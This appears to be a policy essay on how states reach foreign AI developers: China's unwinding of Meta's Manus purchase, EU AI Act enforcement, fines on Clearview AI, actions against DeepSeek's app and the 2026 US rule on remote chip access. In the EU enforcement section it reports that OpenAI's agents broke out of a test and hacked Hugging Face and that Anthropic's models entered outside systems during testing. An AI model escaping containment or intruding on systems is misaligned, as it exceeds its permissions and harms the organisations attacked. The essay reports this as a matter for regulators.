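Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as writing research reports with little supervision. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, built the early versions. In July 2025, two months after an American investment firm led a $75 million funding round, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. It did not seek Chinese approval, according to sources in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The move let Manus avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese restrictions on sending technology abroad, so it was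 regulatory arbitrage, though the rules it avoided did not concern safety.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China opened an investigation in January, summoned the two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale.

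The legal argument depended on Manus's original Beijing company. Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds* reports that Manus had not yet closed it, which gave officials a Chinese firm they could claim authority over. Carl Li, a partner at a Chinese law firm, concluded that a company's place of incorporation no longer settles the matter. Regulators may also consider where the technology came from, where the main research took place and who the founders are.

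At first the order looked hard to enforce, because Meta had already begun to integrate Manus's software. The Irish Times' *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026) cites a person briefed on the decision who suggested that it was mainly a warning against similar deals. But Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again.

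Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* reports that by October, Tencent and other investors had bought the shares back from Meta, a new funding round had raised more than $500 million, and China had lifted the travel bans. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it was advertising were in Beijing. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that the company was preparing products for the Chinese market.

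Singapore did not resist China's order blocking the Meta-Manus deal. Its national development minister said a company's home government decides whether it may relocate to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A host country that wanted to keep the company might have made the order much harder to carry out.

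China succeeded largely because Manus's founders came when it summoned them and then could not leave. A government that needs a court's permission to stop someone travelling could not easily do the same. China also demanded only a single act that outsiders can verify, the cancellation of a sale, whereas a safety rule requires regular information about what a developer is doing. Lizzi Lee, an analyst quoted in Lianhe Zaobao, points out that Manus has no large model of its own. If Manus had sold Meta model weights, returning the shares would not have shown that Meta had kept no copy.

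The case has not stopped other founders from leaving. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that Beijing announced outbound investment rules to restrict such deals less than two months after the order. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* finds that some companies with offshore holding structures moved back to the mainland. Others still relocate to Singapore, but more discreetly, and more of them combine Chinese and foreign founders. Some entrepreneurs now start their companies in Singapore, so officials have no Beijing company to claim.

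## Binding foreign developers through access to the market

Most governments lack the power over a foreign developer's people that China had over Manus's founders, so they have to use something the developer wants from them, usually access to customers. The European Union's AI Act is the main attempt so far to regulate AI models this way. It imposes duties on developers for any model they supply in the EU, wherever it was trained, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

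### When a foreign model is on the EU market

The Act's rules on models cover general-purpose ones, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This threshold is low enough that V3, the model behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app in early 2025, exceeded it by an estimated factor of 33. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply these two figures by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

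The duties fall on the provider, meaning the firm that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the market. Placing a model on the EU market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. Offering hosted access to European customers counts, and so does putting the weights on a public download site. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act, the rules also cover a developer that builds the model into its own product and sells that product in the EU.

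It is less clear whether the Act covers a developer that sells only outside Europe but whose model arrives there inside another company's product. The Future of Life Institute thinks it probably does, but this reading is untested. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer clearly rules out any distribution or use of the model in the EU, the company that brings it in becomes its provider and takes on the duties. Meta's licence for its Llama models might not have met this condition, because it still let Europeans use products that others had built on them.

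A company that trains someone else's model further becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor says it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into the Kimi base, which would put it well over this threshold. It would then have to describe only the data it had added, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). Most derivative models take far less compute, so their makers have no obligations under these rules, even if the extra training has removed the model's refusals.

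### What providers have to do

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets the basic duties, and Article 55 adds more for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
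| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption for open-source models applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. An open-weight model whose licence excludes some users or uses therefore does not qualify.

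The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that compute, so it would have kept its exemption unless the Commission had designated it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by majority vote. The Commission may need this power often, because gains from post-training, like GLM-5.3's, may hardly show in a count of training compute.

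The representative holds a written mandate from the provider, keeps a copy of the documentation and answers the Commission's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. However, the Act allows fines only against the provider of a model, so the Commission can contact the representative but can't collect a fine from it. The open-source exemption also means that some of the developers who are hardest to reach don't have to appoint a representative.

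Compliance was patchy before the Commission could enforce these duties. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no training-data summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI seven months after the duty began. They graded five summaries from other developers, and four passed, including those from small open-source teams. The work was evidently possible, but large companies with large European revenues had not done it while nobody could fine them. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, which may excuse some of the gaps.

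### From a question to a recall

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, which national authorities enforce.

The AI Office can first demand documents and other information about a model. If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access. This can include access to source code, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

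Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an EU regulation in force since 10 August, sets out how a provider must open its model to evaluators, how it can reply to preliminary findings, and how long the Commission has before a case expires.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for those failures as for any other breach. So refusing to answer does little to reduce the fine a foreign developer could face.

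The Act never makes a provider wait for a government test, so the powers don't amount to the example rule. The provider evaluates its own model, and the Commission usually checks afterwards. This may be enough for a hosted model, but not for published weights.

### The first months of enforcement

In spring 2026 the Commission still depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. It had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers.

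Sources differ on the date of those requests. Mätzler, who is well placed to know because his firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, made that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

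The numbers differ too. Mondaq reports that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and training data because they had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and data. That adds up to about 30, so Mondaq probably gave the total for both groups as the figure for the copyright group.

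The safety questions cover security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question is whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. Some advanced developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

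#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The cases that have gone furthest concern American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to a Euronews report that Constantin relays, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates their replies to 24 November.

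Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

These cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The lawyers Constantin cites say the exemption covers the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from a model's development as well as its use, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess such risks. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover some of the periods when a model is most dangerous.

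#### Chinese developers

Virkkunen said in October that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The companies' names, the questions and deadlines they were given, and whether any of them answered are not public. The Commission has announced no proceedings against a Chinese developer. These cases would be the most informative about the Act's reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have European customers and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so their cooperation shows little about how a developer with less to lose in Europe would respond.

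#### Staff and speed

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, which is about four for each of the roughly ten developers that received safety questions. Fortune (2026) reports that the office is expanding. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

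Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. An AI case that opened in January 2027 and took as long would end in early 2029, long after open-weight developers could have matched the model. The Commission can restrict a model before imposing a fine, but only after gathering enough evidence to justify the restriction.

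### What a fine means to two developers

A developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million, because the limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and keeps half of that revenue after paying to run the model, as in the earlier example of compliance costs, it earns €1 billion a year there. It would pay even the largest fine to stay, and it would lose more than three times that amount each year if the Commission ordered its models off the market. The power to restrict a model is therefore the stronger threat, provided the developer believes that the Commission would take a popular product away from European businesses. The Commission would also have to face the US government. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

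The second developer is a laboratory outside Europe with a worldwide turnover of €100 million. It publishes its weights for free and has no revenue, staff or bank account in the EU. Three per cent of its turnover is €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies. On paper, its penalty is harsher than the larger company's, at 15% of a year's turnover rather than 3%.

Courts in EU countries will enforce a Commission fine against property on their territory, but courts elsewhere generally refuse to collect another state's penalties. If the laboratory sees a 5% chance that it will ever have to pay, its expected loss is €750,000, which could easily be less than the cost of complying.

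The Commission can still download such a laboratory's weights, test them without its help and publish the results. An unpaid fine could also hinder the laboratory if it later sought a European office, investors or paying customers, at least until the time limit for collection ran out. The Commission and national regulators can also act against European companies that host the model or build on it.

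### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet, including many of Europeans, and sold police a search engine for faces. European data protection law is written to cover foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. In 2022 the authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored the order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

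The fines come to €95.7 million, and no EU authority has reported collecting any of it. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could then face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

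Britain's data protection authority fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British law did apply and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about whether the law applied to the company.

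Clearview no longer claims to have customers in the EU, and Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using the service, which it could do without Clearview's cooperation. European rules thus kept the product out of the market, but they didn't get Clearview to delete the photographs from its database.

American courts had more success. In 2022, Clearview settled a case under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Illinois is a much smaller market than the EU, but its courts could issue orders that an American company had to obey.

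### Blocking DeepSeek's app

When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, data protection authorities in several countries worried about the personal data it sent to China. Their actions show what happens when a government tries to cut off a foreign AI product, although they did not concern the model's safety.

When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it. DeepSeek later became more cooperative with Italian regulators. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after the company made binding promises to warn users more clearly that its chatbot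 can invent facts.

Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to meet EU rules on sending data abroad or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms to consider such a report but lets them decide whether to remove the app. Neither Apple nor Google is known to have removed it.

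South Korea got the most cooperation from DeepSeek. In February 2025 the company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and, at the regulator's suggestion, suspended new downloads on 15 February. The regulator found that the app had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, rewrote its privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April.

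Timing probably contributed a lot to the Korean result, since DeepSeek was trying to build a user base abroad and the regulator offered a way back into the market. Regulators could also work through Apple and Google, which have a lot to lose in every country involved. A government with similar leverage could use it to enforce the example rule against a hosted model.

None of these actions affected DeepSeek's weights. People in all three countries could still download them or use the model through another company's servers. For data protection this was acceptable, and even helpful, because someone who runs the model on their own computer sends nothing to China. But the same approach would have been counterproductive for a rule against cyberattack tools, because attackers could have kept using the weights after ordinary users lost the app.

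### South Korea's representative duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. The duty applies to companies with no Korean address that had at least 1 trillion won (roughly €600 million) in total revenue in the previous year, 10 billion won (about €6 million) in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day.

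The representative reports to the government on the safety measures that the law requires for the largest models. If the representative breaches its duties, the law treats the breach as the foreign company's own. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or less than €20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea's size test limits the duty to appoint a representative to companies with something to lose, which makes it easier to enforce. But a small laboratory that gives away a very capable model could escape the duty. The EU's duty has no minimum size, but it exempts open-source models without systemic risk. The EU would require the same laboratory to appoint a representative once its model counted as a systemic risk, but if the laboratory refused, the EU would face the problem of collecting any fine.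 The Dutch data protection authority had that problem with Locatefamily.com, a foreign website that it fined €525,000 in 2021 for having no EU representative.

Representatives therefore mostly help with companies that intend to cooperate. They save the regulator months of searching for the right person to ask, and a company's refusal to appoint one is an early sign that it will probably ignore other orders too.

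### Whether such laws intrude on other states

Critics object that a state should govern only what happens on its own territory, and that rules like the EU's reach into other countries. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) questions whether the EU can impose its own copyright conditions on training in the United States or Japan, if the law there allows developers to train on copyrighted works, without disregarding that country's sovereignty. If many governments did the same, one training run would have to satisfy several conflicting laws.

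The EU wants to close the kind of gap that Google used for Google Books. Stability AI relied on a similar gap when the photo agency Getty Images sued it in London. Stability argued that the training had taken place outside Britain. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped the training part of its claim because it lacked evidence that training had taken place in the country, and the court rejected its alternative argument that the model itself was an infringing copy.

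The usual reply to the objection is that the EU regulates what enters its market, as it does with cars and medicines. A developer that dislikes the conditions can sell elsewhere. Rättzén points to a precedent in patent law, which can stop imports of goods made abroad by a patented process. But governments agreed to that rule in treaties, and he thinks copyright needs a similar agreement. Alternatively, he suggests regulating what models produce instead of how developers train them.

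The reply is strongest for safety duties that concern the model itself. Requiring a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is much like requiring a crash test for an imported car. The reply is weaker for duties that concern conduct inside a foreign laboratory, such as how the developer contains a model during testing. Other governments have weak grounds to object, since the United States claims authority over data that American companies store abroad and over chips in foreign data centres.

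A more practical objection is that few states can do this. A small state that copies the EU's law can claim the same authority over foreign developers, but it lacks the large market that gives them a reason to comply. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad. They argue that other countries would do better to regulate the companies that use AI on their own territory and to deal with developers jointly.

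The Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would make the objection hardest to answer, because the tests took place before any sale and largely outside Europe. According to Bloomberg, the Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisation in the EU. If they did, the Commission could say it was responding to harm within the EU, a claim that other states would find much harder to dispute.

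## Reaching training in other countries

A laboratory that earns nothing in a country can ignore that country's fines, but it still needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. The few states that control the supply of these chips can set terms for developers who have no office, customers or bank account there. The United States has gone furthest. Since 2022 it has required a licence to send advanced chips to China, and since 19 November 2026 it has also required one for many foreign data centres that let Chinese companies use such chips over the internet.

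### Why governments can reach training through its inputs

The supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of companies, including the only maker of the machines that print them. Under the United States' foreign direct product rule, American export law covers a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced factory does. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the chip stays subject to American law after it is built into a foreign server.

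Training also takes so many chips that they are hard to overlook. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A single chip would have needed more than 300 years, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for roughly two months. A cluster of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, draws a few megawatts of electricity and comes from suppliers that keep sales records, so it leaves a trail that a file of weights does not.

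However, the government has to withhold chips before training ends. Withholding them later can't remove a model that already exists, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

### How renting chips abroad became a gap

Once Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the most advanced chips, many rented time on chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the top importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

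It was unclear whether this was legal, partly because of guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no product, software or technology. In October 2023 it restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use. It also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, at the same time.

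The House of Representatives tried to settle the question in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill has not become law, and BIS extended chip controls to cloud access without it.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips to train advanced models. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in American regulations.

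The rule covers services to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company does not fall under the rule merely because it has Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad. A developer that moved its whole business to Singapore might therefore escape the rule, provided nobody in China still controlled it, which gives founders a new reason to try what Manus tried.

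#### How much computing power triggers it

A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the limit applies to the combined TPP of all the chips. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A data centre with newer chips reaches the limit with fewer of them.

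The 750-chip limit is low by current standards. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. Even so, 750 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months, so the limit slows the training of such a model but does not prevent it.

AnJie Broad also points out that the text is unclear on whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's covered customers combined. If it applies to each, an operator could train models for several Chinese laboratories at once, each at this slower pace.

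BIS did address other ways of staying under the limit. Separate data centres count as one if their operators connect them to work as a single system. A customer from an unrestricted country also counts if it trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If an operator starts serving covered companies after its chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence.

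The following cases, based on the rule's terms, show where it applies.

| A data centre in Malaysia provides | Remote-access licence needed? |
|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s to a company with headquarters in Beijing | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s to a Singapore subsidiary of that company | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s to a Singapore company that trains a model for the Beijing company | Yes, if the supplier has reason to know |
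| 500 H100s to the Beijing company | Not if it is the only covered customer |
| 2,000 H100s to the Beijing company, only for recommending products to shoppers | No, but the supplier must report it |
| 2,000 H100s to an American company that adapts a Chinese open-weight model for its own product | No |

The last case resembles Cursor's work on Composer 2. The rule depends on who gets the computing power, so it has no effect on Chinese weights that other companies already hold.

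#### Countries, checks and the February deadline

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations, but the rule's summary names only the other five countries.

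A supplier to a foreign data centre must obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns and controls the companies it serves. If the data centre can't or won't provide that evidence, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

Data centres that already served covered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA (2026) reports that BIS, in guidance of 1 December, gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would consider requests case by case. AnJie Broad stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, so a pending application is not enough. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions".

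### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS's threat to cut off chip supplies is strong because a data centre abroad needs new chips every few years to stay in business. BIS can act without a foreign court's help, even if the data centre has no American assets for a court to seize. The European authorities that fined Clearview AI had nothing comparable to withhold from the company.

Detection is harder, because BIS has few officials abroad and relies on companies to investigate each other. Host governments could see more. BIS has told them that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on any country that tolerates evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would show how much computing power a site has but not who uses it, so inspectors would still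 need the customer records.

There are also doubts about how firmly the American government supports the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce it, but the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, evidently to put on record that it came from elsewhere. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

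The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers, and WilmerHale is unsure whether existing law allows every part of the rule. A legal challenge would be difficult because Congress has exempted export controls from much of the usual judicial review, but a data centre operator with a large Chinese customer may think it worth trying.

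BIS also claims that these services have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's capacity. It advises companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past projects "contestable". An operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice may well prefer to contest them, and in the meantime it has little reason to open its records.

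### The first effects

Some companies reacted within days. The News International reported in *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) that Moonshot had recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It also reported that Nvidia had halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

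The most prominent delay is to GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model, which was planned for November. VOA cites a Reuters report of 26 November that the model was behind schedule and that, according to one source, the new restrictions could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for a week by then, and existing services could continue until February, so it can hardly have caused the delay up to that point. The News International attributes the earlier delay to American developers' efforts to stop Zhipu from training on their models' outputs. Zhipu's customers still got an update in the week of the Reuters report, when it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4.

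A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. This worst-case forecast comes from an unnamed source, but it allows a rough estimate of what the rule could achieve.

#### What a longer gap adds to the lag

If Moonshot releases models at regular intervals, the newest one available is on average half an interval old. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve would therefore raise that average age from three months to six.

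The lag also depends on how often Moonshot releases models. If each Moonshot model, when released, equals the best closed model of four months earlier, a new ability in a closed model takes at least four months to appear in a Moonshot model, and up to one full release interval longer if it just misses a release. The average lag is therefore seven months with releases every six months, and ten months with releases every twelve.

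This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. BIS may grant some licences, and the effect would then be smaller.
- Closed models improve steadily, and Moonshot's new models come as close to them as before. With less computing power, they would probably fall further behind, which would lengthen the lag.
- Moonshot publishes nothing important between major releases. GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain from further training of an existing base model, so this assumption is doubtful.
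- No other developer fills the gap. If three laboratories each went from six months to twelve and spaced their releases evenly, somebody would still publish every four months instead of every two. The average wait would grow by one month, not three.

Even if all four hold, the shortest wait is still four months. A government applying the example rule can't choose when in Moonshot's cycle a dangerous closed model will appear, so it would have to get defenders ready within four months.

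### How developers can train without rented American chips

#### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The remote-access rule depends on chips being where their owners say they are. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nobody has proved the diversion in court, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe it had happened.

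Megaspeed's rental business was arguably legal until November, whereas sending restricted chips into China without a licence was already an offence. Tighter limits on renting could therefore make smuggling more attractive to companies that previously had a lawful alternative. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the previous year. The estimate is very uncertain, but even its lowest figure is more than 13 times the rule's limit for a data centre.

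One proposed remedy is for chips to report their approximate location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chips for export to have a way to verify where they are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American lobby, opposes "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) and warns that they could undermine trust in American products. Its opposition is unsurprising because chipmakers would bear the cost and might lose foreign sales, but a foreign buyer could reasonably worry about what else the chips might report.

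#### Chinese chips

Chinese developers can also train on chips from Chinese companies, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He expects the American rule to affect developers differently. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

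BIS has also tried to restrict this alternative. In 2025 it warned companies anywhere in the world that using Ascend chips could break American export law, because Huawei may have used American technology to make them. The November rule also makes it harder for chip factories outside China to accept orders from designers in restricted countries. But American officials have little power over Huawei chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese data centre.

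Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the switch to Chinese chips could make China's industry less exposed to foreign restrictions later. If he is right, the United States will have less influence over Chinese developers later because it is using that influence now. American encryption controls likewise encouraged foreign alternatives in the 1990s.

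#### More efficient training

A fixed limit on chips also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI has estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, 750 chips could do in 16 months what takes 3,000 today. BIS could lower the limit, but it would then have to license many more ordinary customers. American developers can use the same methods on larger clusters, so greater efficiency does little to close the gap between them and foreign developers, but it does make any particular dangerous ability achievable with a smaller cluster.

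#### Distillation

A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation, needs less compute to reach a similar level. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers. According to The News International, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

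Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. The denial and the accusations could both be true, since a company might collect another's outputs and benefit little from them. Zhipu did not respond when Axios asked about similar suspicions over GLM-5.2. The American developers have the account records, but they also have a commercial interest in portraying their rivals as copying them, and no independent body has published a check of their evidence.

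Chan expects blocks on distillation to take effect sooner than limits on overseas compute, because developers use other models' outputs mainly in post-training, which produces the updates between flagship models. Limits on overseas compute affect the large first training run behind each flagship. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. The increase would be three to six months, at least as much as the three months calculated for Moonshot. However, this is a second-hand account of an internal estimate, and a complete block is unlikely while the American models remain on sale to the public.

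#### Training spread over many sites

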